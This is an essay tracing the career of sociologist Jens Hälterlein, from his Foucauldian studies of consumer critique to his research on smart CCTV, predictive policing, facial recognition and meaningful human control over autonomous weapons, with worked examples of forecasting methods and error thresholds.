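# Jens Hälterlein: career and work of a sociologist of security technologies

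## Studies in Jena and research on consumer society, 1999 to 2017

Jens Hälterlein is a German sociologist who studies security technologies: video surveillance, predictive policing (the use of data and algorithms to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved), facial recognition and, most recently, artificial intelligence in weapons. For roughly his first ten years as a researcher, he wrote about consumer society and its critics, and his only monograph dates from that period. About a dozen of the 53 items that Paderborn University lists under his name deal with consumption. They appeared between 2008 and 2017. In them he began using the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, and he has used them since.

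Hälterlein began a Master's course in sociology, political science and philosophy at Friedrich Schiller University Jena in 1999, according to his CV at the Center for Security and Society, a University of Freiburg research centre where he later worked. He spent 2003 to 2004 on European studies at Paris III (Sorbonne Nouvelle) and finished the Jena course in 2005. Paderborn dates his master's thesis, *Normativität und Kontingenz* ("Normativity and Contingency"), to 2006. From 2007 to 2010 he was a doctoral student in Jena on a full grant.

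According to the German National Library, Hälterlein's book *Die Regierung des Konsums* (2015) ("The Government of Consumption") is a revised version of his 2011 dissertation. In 2011 he also joined a project on automated video surveillance at the University of Potsdam, and in 2013 he moved to the Technical University of Berlin. For some years, he therefore published on both consumption and video surveillance.

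### Governmentality at the supermarket till

The word "Regierung" in the book's title refers to governing in Foucault's sense, not to the German cabinet. In lectures in Paris in 1978 and 1979, Foucault returned to an older and wider sense of governing, in which a priest governs souls and a person can govern himself. Governmentality is his term for ways of governing people by shaping how they govern themselves, rather than by command alone. This kind of governing leaves people free to choose but influences what they know, what they want and what they think a decent person would do.

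Take a shopper who has to get the groceries home and is wondering about a plastic bag. Marianne Heinze, in *Verantwortung tragen*, a paper on the German debate about sustainable consumption, looked closely at this case, and her material shows the steps well. (Her title is a pun: the German phrase means to bear responsibility, and also to carry it, as one carries a bag.)

The process starts with a description of the danger. Some of the harm from plastic is visible, such as seabirds dead in the rubbish, but shoppers depend on laboratories and experts to know about the microplastics and softening agents in food and packaging. The next step is to define the right sort of person, who in today's debate is the "consumer citizen", informed and morally good, who takes responsibility for the planet and the grandchildren by buying well. The checkout is then rearranged to offer bags of paper, cloth or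 recycled plastic at a higher price, and customers who buy them are paying partly for a good conscience.

Shoppers then govern themselves. Heinze mentions the film director Werner Boote, who had his blood tested for plastics while making the documentary *Plastic Planet* (2009) and then drastically cut his use of plastic, although nobody had ordered him to.

Regulation still played a part. A European directive came in 2015, and in 2016 the German environment ministry and the retailers' association agreed to cut the number of free plastic bags. Heinze is puzzled that shoppers did not protest at losing something handy and free. She attributes this partly to marketing that made the word "responsibility" sound less burdensome. She quotes a trend researcher, Stephan Grünewald, who advised presenting bans as a gain rather than a sacrifice and letting people who avoid plastic bags feel like rescuers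 of the environment.

Fewer plastic bags are presumably a good thing, but a sociologist may still worry about who is held responsible for the problem. It has become, at least in part, a test of the shopper's character, although packaging firms and legislators could also have answered for it. Scholars who follow Foucault often call this "neoliberal". They use the word for more than a smaller state or lower taxes. It refers to a style of rule in which people learn to treat themselves as small enterprises, responsible for their own risks and the results of their own choices.

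A well-known weakness of this approach is that a label or a ministry's brochure is good evidence of what somebody wanted shoppers to become, but much poorer evidence that they became it. Heinze acknowledges this when she calls the sustainable consumer an ideal image, since purchases depend on much besides values. One remedy is to talk to consumers, as Yusif Idies (2015) did for a dissertation on critical consumption, with the help of people in Leipzig from the circle around the green shopping website Utopia.de. According to Heinze, he found that being a critical consumer gets its meaning only through the shared talk and practices that go with it. Judging by their titles, Hälterlein's own texts focus more on the talk than on the practices, although a paper for the 2010 German sociologists' congress covered both the critique of consumer society and the practice of consumption.

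Two terms from his later work are also useful here. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how society shapes science and technology and how they shape society. An STS scholar would ask who decided what a surveillance camera is for, and how it affects the people who run it. Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat that justifies special measures. Migration is a standard example. Once officials and the press describe it as a danger, measures become acceptable that would have seemed excessive when it was treated as a matter of housing and jobs. Hälterlein wrote a glossary entry on securitisation in 2024. Both ideas fit with governmentality, because all three concern how people define a problem before they try to solve it.

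### Between asceticism and the green lifestyle

Hälterlein's earliest article on consumption, from 2008, was about organic food and had the subtitle "between consumerism and asceticism". The title of a 2010 chapter, *Der Geist der Askese und die konsumistische Ethik* ("The Spirit of Asceticism and the Consumerist Ethic"), pairs the same ideas and plays on Max Weber's argument that the spirit of capitalism came from a Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial.

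This opposition was current in German environmental politics. Oliver Geden found that climate-conscious shoppers were split. Some held to an ethic of renunciation, long established in the environmental movement, whose maxim was to live well rather than own much. Others, known to marketers as LOHAS (for "Lifestyle of Health and Sustainability"), combined a sense of global responsibility with open pleasure in buying things. They wanted to redirect the flow of materials and energy more than reduce it. Geden quotes the motto of Utopia.de, "Kauf Dir eine bessere Welt" ("Buy yourself a better world").

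The second group, LOHAS shoppers, is the more interesting one for a student of governmentality, because its members stay in the market, spend more and examine their own conduct without being prompted. Ascetics are hard to govern through the market because they keep withdrawing from it. *Nachhaltiger Konsum* ("Sustainable Consumption"), a chapter that Hälterlein published in 2011, is subtitled "neoliberal subjects between green lifestyle and social responsibility". "Subject" here has both of Foucault's senses, a person who acts and a person whom some power has formed. The subtitle therefore places both the pleasure and the duty of green shopping within a neoliberal way of governing, though a more sympathetic observer might have seen some resistance to it, at least in the duty. *Freiheit macht Spaß* ("Freedom Is Fun"), a 2012 chapter on "the governmentality of pleasure", extends this idea to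 amusement in general.

Another 2011 chapter, "Neither consumerism nor asceticism – interpassivity!", promises to discuss the critical potential of driving an SUV. Interpassivity, a notion from the philosophers Robert Pfaller and Slavoj Žižek, means letting something else do one's enjoying, as when a person records films and never watches them, or leaves the laughing to a comedy's laugh track. The proposal is plainly half a provocation, but it fits the problem he had set himself. If both enthusiastic and conscientious buyers do what the market needs, a critic has to look for a third attitude, which may seem strange.

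### The book and the fate of criticism

*Die Regierung des Konsums* is a 184-page book published by Springer VS in Wiesbaden. The German National Library files it under economic sociology and the history of consumer society in Germany. Its other subject terms are market economy, neoliberalism, the history of economic doctrine, political steering, disciplining and personal responsibility.

Two of these terms, disciplining and self-responsibility, make most sense together. Foucault used "discipline" for power that works by drill and supervision, as in a barracks or a factory, and distinguished it from government that works through people's freedom. The book may trace a change from the first to the second in how consumers were governed, but the library's terms come in no order, and it may well treat the two as existing side by side. Heinze describes how widely the demands on consumers have varied,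 from buying more to help the nation to saving, mending and reusing in times of shortage.

The entry for economic doctrine is suggestive too. Foucault gave a large part of his 1979 lectures to the German ordoliberals, the economists behind the post-war "social market economy", who held that a free market exists only where a state builds and guards the framework for it. For somebody writing about German consumers with Foucault in hand, that was the obvious place to start. (Hälterlein came back to ordoliberalism in 2024, in an article on German AI policy.)

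*Die Manipulation der Bedürfnisse* (2014) ("The Manipulation of Needs"), an article from the same period as the book, shows most clearly what part the critics of consumption play in this history. Paderborn lists it under 2015. Hälterlein writes that a climate hostile to advertising developed in West Germany in the decades after the Second World War. It began among intellectuals, both conservative and left-wing, and later spread to a broad public, until the advertising industry believed that its existence was at stake. The hostility ended abruptly towards the end of the 1970s, when scholars and the public changed their view of advertising. The industry then entered a calmer period which, in his judgement, has lasted ever since.

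To explain the turn, he borrows a model of social change from Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello, two French sociologists best known for *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999). They argue that capitalism cannot motivate people by profit alone, since most people see little of it, so it needs a justification, which they call its "spirit". When critics attack this justification, firms adopt some of the critics' demands, and the criticism loses its force because it has been partly met. In their main example, the rebels of 1968 complained that work was rigid and soulless. By the 1990s, management handbooks were recommending autonomy, creativity and flat hierarchies, but workers had also lost a good deal of security.

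With the phrase "spirit of advertising" in his subtitle, Hälterlein applies the model to a single industry. Critics had accused advertisers of creating needs that people would not otherwise have had. If the model holds, advertisers should learn from the accusation and address a customer who is critical, choosy and hard to fool.

This connects to governmentality. If advertising manipulates people's needs, nobody can fairly blame them for what they buy. Once scholars and advertisers agree that customers know their own minds, customers can be held responsible for sweatshops and climate change. The end of the manipulation theory would therefore have helped make possible the idea of the responsible shopper in the later debate. Hälterlein's texts suggest this argument, which is probably the most interesting idea in this part of his work.

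Hostility to advertising might have faded for reasons other than the mechanism Boltanski and Chiapello describe. Critics could have moved on to nuclear power, or a generation that grew up with television could have minded commercials less. Their mechanism explains the change only if advertisers changed what they did in response to their critics. An abrupt end to the hostility is also slightly hard to reconcile with their model, in which absorbing criticism tends to take years.

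Heinze's paper includes a small example that fits the model rather well. Around 1970 the West German alternative scene completely rejected consumer society, and one Cologne group wrote that the so-called standard of living served only to drive production and lull people. By the end of the decade the fair-trade company GEPA had coined the slogan "Jute statt Plastik" ("Jute instead of plastic"), and a rough jute bag had become a symbol of protest against consumer society and of a different way of life. Softer cotton bags have since replaced it nearly everywhere. They suit people's clothes, and publishers, foundations and political parties advertise on them by printing their names.

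*Habermas und der Neoliberalismus* (2017), the last of the consumption texts, makes the claim most sharply. Jürgen Habermas is the leading figure of the second generation of the Frankfurt School and is not usually considered a neoliberal. As a young man he wrote against a culture of passive consumption, and in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) he described how a public that debated culture had turned into one that consumed it. Hälterlein's subtitle is "on the discourse of consumer critique and its effects", and the word "effects" shifts the question from whether Habermas was right to what such criticism brought about. Read alongside the advertising article, the title suggests that critics who called for independent, reflective consumers unintentionally helped to supply neoliberalism with the kind of consumer it needed.

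Habermas had already made the strongest objection here, though against Foucault, in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He complained that Foucault describes power in a tone of protest but can give no reason to resist it, because he treats every standard of judgement as another product of power. The objection also applies to a sociology of criticism. If calls for responsible shopping serve neoliberal government, as calls for thoughtful consumers did, it is fair to ask what the sociologist's own criticism serves, and by what standard he prefers one outcome to another. A Foucauldian can reply that showing how an arrangement came about weakens its hold on people, because they see that it could have been otherwise. That reply is reasonable but limited, since it does not tell consumers how they should shop.

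Others working with the same ideas have been more willing to give practical advice. Franziska Wittau's *Richtig konsumieren?!* ("Consuming Correctly?!") treats consumer education as part of the government of the self and draws conclusions about how teachers should design it. Hälterlein did not give such advice in his own studies of consumption. He published nothing more on the subject after 2017, and surveillance and disaster relief, which had taken up a growing share of his time since 2011, became his main work.

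## Research on video surveillance, disaster relief and policing, 2011 to 2024

Between 2011 and his move to Paderborn, Hälterlein worked on five externally funded research projects at four universities. He led only the last one, for which his CV at the Center for Security and Society has no dates.

| Years | Project | University | Funder | His role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | MuViT (sociological part) | Potsdam | German research ministry | research assistant |
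| 2013–2015 | VideoSense | TU Berlin | European Union | research assistant |
| 2016–2019 | RESIBES | Freiburg | German research ministry | research associate |
| 2019–2020 | AI as "virtual citizens" | Hagen | Volkswagen Foundation | research assistant |
| undated | Artificial Intelligence and Civil Security | Freiburg | Fritz Thyssen Foundation | principal investigator |

### "Smart" cameras and the privacy argument

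MuViT, short for the German words for pattern recognition and video tracking, began in May 2010 with three years' funding from the ministry's civil security programme. The project covered camera systems that use software to analyse images. Ethicists in Tübingen asked which uses would be acceptable, psychologists in Würzburg tested in the laboratory how people react to such cameras, and lawyers in Würzburg and Freiburg examined German and foreign law. The sociologists in Potsdam were to analyse the public debate first and then follow a trial on public transport. Paderborn University lists Hälterlein as the author of their final report (2013).

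In 2013 Hälterlein also published an article with Norma Möllers, a Potsdam colleague, on how Germans discussed "smart" CCTV between 2006 and 2010. They used "smart" for systems that alert an operator when something of interest happens, so that nobody has to watch the screens all day. Möllers included the article in her dissertation, *Forschen im Kontext von Videoüberwachung* (2015).

Most surveillance scholars had by then abandoned the concept of privacy because they found it too narrow to cover discrimination or inequality, and because its meaning varies between cultures and institutions. Möllers and Hälterlein sympathised, but the word kept appearing in their material, so they treated privacy as something people argue about and asked how the argument affected the technology.

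Their first three search terms produced only about 20 articles. After learning the engineers' vocabulary, they searched with 34 combinations of terms and found about 400 articles. They read them all twice and kept 117 documents: 44 from newspapers, 65 from blogs and online magazines and 8 from parliaments. They coded these line by line, noting what was presented as the cause of a problem, who was blamed, what solution was proposed, who should carry it out and which value was at stake. This procedure comes from grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material. For the theory, they used Reiner Keller's approach to discourse, which draws partly on Foucault.

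Four accounts of smart CCTV recurred in the debate: it would help against crime and terrorism, it would make up for inattentive and expensive guards, it would predict mass panics, or it threatened personal liberty. Only the last was critical, and the people who gave it nearly always meant data protection. German law protects "informational self-determination", a person's control over the release and use of personal data. This protection covers the deletion of footage and signs beside cameras, but it does not help someone whom guards single out for their skin colour. Möllers and Hälterlein had expected complaints about discrimination and about the guards' jobs, but neither issue played any real part in the debate.

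From this they concluded, paradoxically, that the privacy critics may have helped advance smart CCTV. Data protection rules are precise enough for programmers to build into a system, and the government had begun to require privacy experts in most development projects. A system that met the rules would leave these critics with little to object to.

The documents show well what the critics discussed, but they cannot show that developers or officials changed course in response, which the paper suggests only as a hypothesis. Documents from NGOs and trade unions were excluded to save time, although union papers are the most obvious place to look for complaints about deskilled guards.

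Hälterlein wrote a 2014 article with Möllers and Tina Spies about university researchers who were working on automated surveillance and were expected to behave like entrepreneurs. The article uses the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's idea of "articulation", in which a person combines, in a particular way, the roles that competing discourses offer. This partly closes the gap between talk and practice that the research on consumption had left. In her own fieldwork, Möllers found that the developers preferred solutions that suited their discipline to ones that would work in practice, and that they learned to stage their usefulness for the funder.

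VideoSense's full name included the phrase "Ethically-guided and Privacy-Respecting Video Analytics in Security". Hälterlein wrote two of the project's reports, one on the context of video analytics and one on its social impact. He also contributed to *Intelligente Videoüberwachung*, a practical guide by Koch, Held and colleagues. According to his own analysis, such accompanying research may help a surveillance technology win acceptance. Möllers and Maja Apelt of the Potsdam group had recognized this problem early, pointing out in 2011 that MuViT was itself part of the debate being studied.

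### Volunteers, "virtual citizens" and the turn to AI

Hälterlein began working on disaster relief when he evaluated, with Apelt and others, how the German charity alliance Aktion Deutschland Hilft had responded to the floods of 2013. The RESIBES project, which followed in Freiburg, dealt with networks of volunteers who could help in a crisis. He developed and assessed ways of communicating with such a network and organising it, and wrote the final report (2020). Two co-written chapters, from 2017 and 2022, connect the integration of volunteers with "resilience", the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, as an aim of German security research. The resilient citizen somewhat resembles the responsible shopper, since a state that relies on resilient citizens also passes part of a public task on to them.

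The Hagen project, on AI as "virtual citizens" in a plural and dynamic society, was the first with AI in its title, but the phrase "virtual citizens" does not appear in his publication list. His interest in forecasting began earlier. In 2018 he and Lars Ostermeier edited a journal issue on predictive security technologies, and in 2020 he wrote about AI forecasts of security-relevant events and their effects on securitisation. He continued this work in the Freiburg project he led on AI and civil security.

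### Three ways to forecast a burglary

Computer forecasts of crime hot spots date from around 2009, according to a history the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson gave at the US National Academies. Police forces hoped the software would be objective and help them use their officers well. They mostly responded to a forecast by sending more officers to the area to deter crime.

*Epistemologies of predictive policing* (2021) starts from the complaint that predictive policing is treated as a panacea although too little is known about how its methods perform. Hälterlein uses "epistemology", which usually means a theory of knowledge, for a way of making future crimes knowable so that police can act on them. He distinguishes three: mathematical social science, social physics and machine learning.

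Mathematical social science begins with a theory about people. A criminologist might suppose that burglars weigh effort and risk against gain, and so prefer houses they can enter unseen and leave quickly. The analyst turns this theory into measurable features of a place, uses past burglaries to estimate how much each feature matters, and calculates a risk. This approach assumes that crime has reasons, so its forecasts include an explanation.

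Social physics looks for regularities in the events themselves, as a physicist does with particles or earthquakes, and can leave motives aside. PredPol, the best-known company in the field, is the obvious candidate for this label. Its mathematicians took their inspiration from an algorithm by a French seismologist, as Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, reports. A large earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and a burglary seems to do the same for further burglaries. In its general form the model is

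λ(x, t) = μ(x) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, t − tᵢ)

λ is the expected rate of crime at place x and time t, and μ is the background rate at that place. Each earlier crime i, at place xᵢ and time tᵢ, raises the expected rate by g, which shrinks with distance and time.

In machine learning, the analyst gives the computer data on past crimes and as many other variables as are available, and an algorithm searches for the combination that best predicts the outcome. This requires no theory of how burglars behave and no analogy with earthquakes. The only assumption about crime is that patterns in the old data will continue. The resulting correlation may have no meaning that a criminologist would recognise.

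A small example shows how far apart the readings can be. The streets and all the numbers are invented, purely as an illustration.

| Street | Burglaries in the previous year | Burglaries last week | Theory-based risk score | Expected burglaries next week, aftershock model | Decision trees voting "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash Street | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.12 | 190 of 500 |
| Birch Street | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 205 of 500 |
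| Cedar Street | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.06 | 310 of 500 |

For the theory-based score, suppose the town's burglary record shows that the risk is twice as high where a lane runs behind the houses and 1.5 times as high near a motorway exit. Ash Street has both, so its score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Cedar Street has only the lane and Birch Street has neither, so the patrol car goes to Ash Street.

The aftershock model divides the previous year's burglaries by 52 to get a weekly background rate, then adds 0.15 for each burglary last week. This gives Birch Street 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36 expected burglaries, three times as many as Ash Street, so the car goes to Birch Street.

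An example of machine learning would be a "random forest" of 500 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions that the algorithm has derived from part of the data. The data include the weather, school holidays and emergency calls as well as the burglaries. In this example, 310 of the trees vote for Cedar Street, and an officer who asks why can get no better explanation than that number.

Hälterlein compares the three epistemologies by the genesis, scope, intelligibility and accessibility of the knowledge they produce. The genesis of a forecast affects the standing of criminologists. In the example, they are indispensable for the score on Ash Street but hardly needed for the vote on Cedar Street. Scope is the range of crimes a method can forecast. An aftershock model suits burglary and car theft much better than fraud or domestic violence, so a police force that relies on it may focus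 on some offenders and overlook others.

An algorithm can be intelligible without being accessible, and the reverse is also possible. PredPol's aftershock idea is easy to explain, but according to Benbouzid, the company kept its source code as a trade secret. A random forest may be open to everybody and still be a black box to the officers who have to rely on it.

Lally (2021) states one objection in the title of an article, *'It makes almost no difference which algorithm you use'*. If most programs send the car to much the same streets, classifying their epistemologies seems to be of little practical use. The classification would still matter for accountability, because a resident of Ash Street can dispute a claim about back lanes, whereas a resident of Cedar Street has nothing to dispute. The boundaries between the three approaches are also less firm than their names suggest. A second burglary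 next door can equally count as an aftershock or as the choice of a rational burglar who now knows the area, in which case the same pattern belongs to criminology. All three approaches also depend on crimes that somebody reported or the police discovered, so more patrols in a street can produce more recorded crime there and therefore a higher forecast.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. But forecasts about streets, like the three above, remain lawful.

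### Facial recognition and the call for a ban

Facial recognition shifts the focus of policing from places back to persons. In the handbook chapter *Facial Recognition in Law Enforcement* (2023), Hälterlein presents it as an answer to the problems of video surveillance and explains two techniques. The older one, eigenfaces, describes each face as an average face plus a weighted mix of standard patterns, and compares the weights. The other uses a convolutional neural network, which learns from many pictures which features distinguish people and turns each face into a string of numbers. Two pictures with similar strings probably show the same person.

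He made the political case in April 2024 in Bürgerrechte & Polizei/CILIP, a Berlin journal on civil rights and policing. He accepts that facial recognition algorithms have improved in tests, but argues that little of this improvement had carried over to use on the street. In 2010, the best algorithm in trials by the US standards institute NIST identified 92 per cent of people in police photographs from a database of 1.6 million pictures. By 2018, the best could match a profile shot taken in real conditions with a frontal picture about as accurately as their predecessors had matched two frontal pictures a decade earlier.

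His main evidence comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019 and commissioned an independent study from the University of Essex. The software flagged 42 passers-by. Control room staff dismissed 16 alerts and officers stopped 22 people, but the software had correctly identified only 8 of them. The police nevertheless called the rate of false positives "tiny", given the many thousands of faces scanned.

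The police and their critics can both be right, because the police measure false alerts as a share of the innocent people scanned, while critics measure them as a share of all alerts. Suppose that 50,000 people pass a camera, ten of them wanted, and that the system recognises 80 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will produce 8 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so 99.9 per cent of innocent people are not flagged, but about six alerts in seven are wrong.

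The same distinction weakens part of Hälterlein's argument about the test at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The Federal Police had not fixed in advance what would count as a good result, reported an accuracy of 80 per cent and declared the systems fit for use. Hälterlein fairly objects that individual systems had hit rates of between 12 and 65.8 per cent, citing Eireiner's *Imminent dystopia?* (2020), a study of the media coverage. He adds that even 80 per cent would mean an intolerable number of false alarms, but this does not follow, because a hit rate measures the share of wanted people a system finds, and the number of false alarms depends on a separate rate.

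Operators can lower the threshold at which the system reports a match to miss fewer wanted people, but this brings more false alarms. Staff then have to judge the alerts, and Hälterlein warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it enough. They may act on a false match, or overlook a wanted person on camera because the system reported no match. He bases this on research into other decision systems. The London figures fit it only partly, since the control room rejected more than a third of the alerts, though officers still stopped 14 misidentified people.

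The police's case for facial recognition has become stronger since Hälterlein wrote. By the Metropolitan Police's own count, its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, which led to about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, and 962 arrests. It is no longer plausible that the technology fails outside the laboratory, although these figures do not show that crime fell. His claim that facial recognition brings more unfounded police checks instead of more security therefore needs revising, at least for London.

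His argument about discrimination has held up better. NIST had found higher error rates for faces classified as female, African American or Asian, because the training pictures were mostly of white men. Eight of the ten people in London's false alerts were Black, which is concerning even in so small a sample. Manufacturers propose more balanced training data, but Hälterlein objects that someone must first sort the pictures by "gender" and "race", which builds disputed social categories into the software as if they were biological facts. Better data also don't determine how the police use the system. The Indian police retrained their algorithms with pictures of Bollywood actors to correct for mainly white data, then used them to monitor Muslim minorities. Hälterlein concludes that only an extensive ban can protect citizens, and worries that voluntary ethics codes will make binding law look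 unnecessary.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, except to find missing people and certain victims, prevent terrorist attacks and other grave threats, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A national law must permit each such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. In his article, Hälterlein had reported a warning from the campaign Reclaim Your Face that exceptions would legitimise and spread the technology. Police in Hesse began using live recognition around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025, which lends some support to that warning.

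German lawyers and activists also dispute the existing practice. The legal study *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung* reports that the police have used facial recognition to identify unknown suspects for about two decades. It finds no legal basis for this and proposes a regulation. In September 2024, AlgorithmWatch's *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen* urged the Bundestag to strike new biometric powers from two security bills, arguing that they violated European law and the constitution. Hälterlein's demand goes further than the legal study's proposal, because a sound statute would supply the missing legal basis but would not stop the police from using an accurate system against a minority.

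*Technological Expectations and the Making of Europe* (Hälterlein 2022), an article on European integration, also discusses the AI Act. Hälterlein argues that European politicians have used hopes and fears about technology both to regulate it and to build a political community. The promise of an "Atomic Age" of cheap energy helped to justify the nuclear community Euratom, founded by treaty in 1957 after plans for a European army had failed. The promise of security through technology shaped the EU's security research, which was part of the same framework programmes that had funded VideoSense. With "human-centric AI", the EU is trying to win back its citizens' trust in a time of crisis. Hälterlein works mainly from treaties, reports and other policy documents and does not examine the negotiations behind them. He can therefore show that officials relied on these promises in public, but is less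 able to show how much the promises influenced the governments that signed the treaties.

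## The move to Paderborn and the question of human control over weapons, 2022 to 2025

Hälterlein most likely moved to Paderborn University in 2022. Neither his Freiburg CV nor the Paderborn directory gives the date, but the project he led in Freiburg ran from 2020 to 2022, according to the contributor notes in Bächle and Bareis's edited volume *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), and the research network he joined in Paderborn started in April 2022. Paderborn University's *Staff at the Department of Media Studies* lists him as a research associate, and according to the contributor notes he was also the network's scientific coordinator.

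The network is called "Meaningful Human Control – Autonomous Weapon Systems between Regulation and Reflection", or MeHuCo. Jutta Weber, Paderborn's professor of media sociology and a scholar of science and technology studies, leads it. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Meaningful human control is the demand that humans keep real control over the use of force. A soldier who presses "confirm" whenever a screen lights up has only formal control, but people disagree about what more is needed. *Scenarios of Interaction*, a MeHuCo project at the University of Bonn on the interfaces between operators and weapons, starts from the observation that the phrase "meaningful human control" has a calming effect in public debate but is often vague.

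According to Paderborn University, the German research ministry gave MeHuCo about 2.25 million euros. The partners are the universities of Bonn, Hamburg and Hanover and Ostfalia University in Wolfenbüttel. The first phase ran from April 2022 to March 2026, and Paderborn University's *Mediensoziologie* lists a second from April 2026 to March 2028. The network funds fellowships for researchers from the Global South, and in May 2024 fellows from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Zimbabwe met in Paderborn. That month Hälterlein and Weber held an international conference on "Imaginations of Autonomy". Like MuViT, MeHuCo is part of the debate it studies, but in its case this is deliberate, since one of its aims is to start debates in civil society.

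### "AI Made in Germany"

Hälterlein's article on German AI policy came out during this period, although it does not deal with weapons. In its key points of July 2018, the German Federal Government wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a globally recognised quality mark and described promoting the responsible use of AI as its duty. It later promised three billion euros by 2025, according to its *AI – a brand for Germany*.

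Hälterlein, in *Imagining and Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reads this strategy as ordoliberal. Walter Eucken and the other ordoliberals wanted the state to guard the framework of the market, because they thought that competition left to itself destroys itself as firms form cartels, but to go no further, because they thought that central planning destroys freedom. Hälterlein finds the same balance in the AI strategy. The government fears that citizens may lose their rights and their trust in the technology if it governs AI too little, and that German firms may fall behind American and Chinese ones if it governs AI too much. "Human-centric" AI is supposed to address both fears by protecting citizens and giving German products a selling point.

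In a later summary, Hälterlein says that the German and EU strategies rely mainly on "soft law", meaning voluntary codes and ethical principles that developers build into their designs. Only high-risk systems need certification, and only very risky ones may face restrictions or a ban.

The ordoliberal label fits the German strategy's balancing better than its soft law. Binding rules are the core of ordoliberalism, and people who apply it to AI today tend to look for such rules. *In Search of Laws of Robotics*, from the think tank cep, draws on ordoliberal theory for constitutional principles that could govern AI. *The E.U.'s artificial intelligence act*, an "ordoliberal assessment" of that law, proposes reforms to it. An ordoliberal could therefore object that the German strategy relies too much on soft law.

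Both strategies leave out weapons and refer to military strategies that governments had yet to write.

### An operator and a label of 83 per cent

Hälterlein and Weber took up the military side in 2024, in an article for the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*. Following Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, they argue that autonomy belongs to a human-machine assemblage, an arrangement of people, software, data and devices whose actions nobody can credit to any single part. They reject both the view that autonomy belongs to the machine, held by supporters of autonomous weapons, and the view that it belongs to the operator, tacitly held by critics who call for meaningful human control.

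Drone warfare illustrates their point. In a "signature strike", a crew attacks people because their behaviour fits a pattern. Analysts chose the data, programmers wrote the software that searches it, and the crew sees the result on video from far away. It is hard to say which of them decided that someone should die. Each part of the assemblage influences the others, but they are not equals, since a machine registers very little of what its users do.

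Armed forces in France, the United States and NATO have responded to criticism by committing themselves to "responsible" AI. Hälterlein and Weber examine this promise in the case of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project for a network of crewed aircraft, drones and shared data systems, planned for about 2040. A "combat cloud" was to connect the parts and help people observe, orient, decide and act faster, a cycle soldiers call the OODA loop. In 2019 the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and Airbus Defence and Space set up a working group on the ethics and law of FCAS. Ministries, academics, think tanks and churches took part, but all were German.

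The group built an Ethical AI Demonstrator, which simulates a decision support system. In one scenario, drones look for enemy air defences and software marks what it recognises on an aerial picture. Hälterlein and Weber examine a screenshot in which the software has labelled one vehicle as a Russian SA-22 air-defence system, with a probability of 83 per cent. An enlarged picture has red squares around the vehicle's "cannon" and "radar", and green ticks appear beside the abbreviations for rules of engagement and signals intelligence. The operator can click buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate". The designers want her to understand why the software chose this vehicle before she confirms it as a target.

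Hälterlein and Weber reply that if she does all the background checks on every vehicle, she loses most of the time the software was meant to save. If she skips the checks, she has to trust the software blindly, and they see no reason to think FCAS would make fewer mistakes than other systems.

They also doubt that she would learn much from the checks. A red square around a radar does not show how the software identified it as a radar, or as part of an SA-22 rather than some other vehicle. Image recognition often uses artificial neural networks, whose workings even experts cannot follow in detail. Hälterlein had raised the same problem of intelligibility in his article on predictive policing.

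The screenshot shows only two vehicles, and the other has a probability of 79 per cent. On a busy street there might be dozens, civilian and military, friendly and hostile, and the software would have to select some for the operator. As with facial recognition, somebody has to set a threshold, in this case the probability above which the software flags a vehicle as a likely target. In an invented example of the threshold's effect, 10 of 100 vehicles are targets, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each vehicle.

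| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 18 | 3 |
| Targets missed | 1 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Time to check every flag | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

The low threshold endangers 18 vehicles that are not targets, and the high one leaves four enemy weapons able to fire. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but as long as it makes mistakes, whoever sets the threshold has to trade one kind for the other.

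Automation bias, which Hälterlein had already warned of in facial recognition, makes both errors worse. An operator commits an "error of commission" when she follows a wrong recommendation, such as by attacking one of the 18. She commits an "error of omission" when she overlooks a target because the software did not flag it. Hälterlein and Weber cite Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training and instructions to verify do not prevent the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person at the screen may not correct it. A figure like 83 per cent may strengthen the bias because it looks objective.

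Their most serious example is from the Iraq War, when American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets, one British and one American, killing three aircrew. They date this to 2004, but it happened in the first weeks of the war, in 2003.

Hälterlein and Weber conclude that it would be wrong to hold operators fully responsible for such errors. In their view, meaningful human control would require armed forces to give up the speed that automation brings, and even then real control "does not seem feasible".

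### The case made by Koch and Rieks

Two supporters of FCAS, Wolfgang Koch and Ansgar Rieks, gave the opposing view in the same issue of Ethics and Armed Forces, in the interview *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*. Koch ("W. K." in the printed answers) is professor of computer science in Bonn and chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE. Rieks ("A. R.") is a retired lieutenant general who was deputy chief of the German air force until 2023.

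They argue that Germany's likely enemies already use AI to decide faster, so an air force without it would lose. Rieks adds that a more precise picture of the battlefield helps soldiers keep to ethical standards. He also argues that AI keeps people involved in decisions they would otherwise be too slow to make, rather than pushing them out, provided that the system indicates how certain it is and the pilot can always override it.

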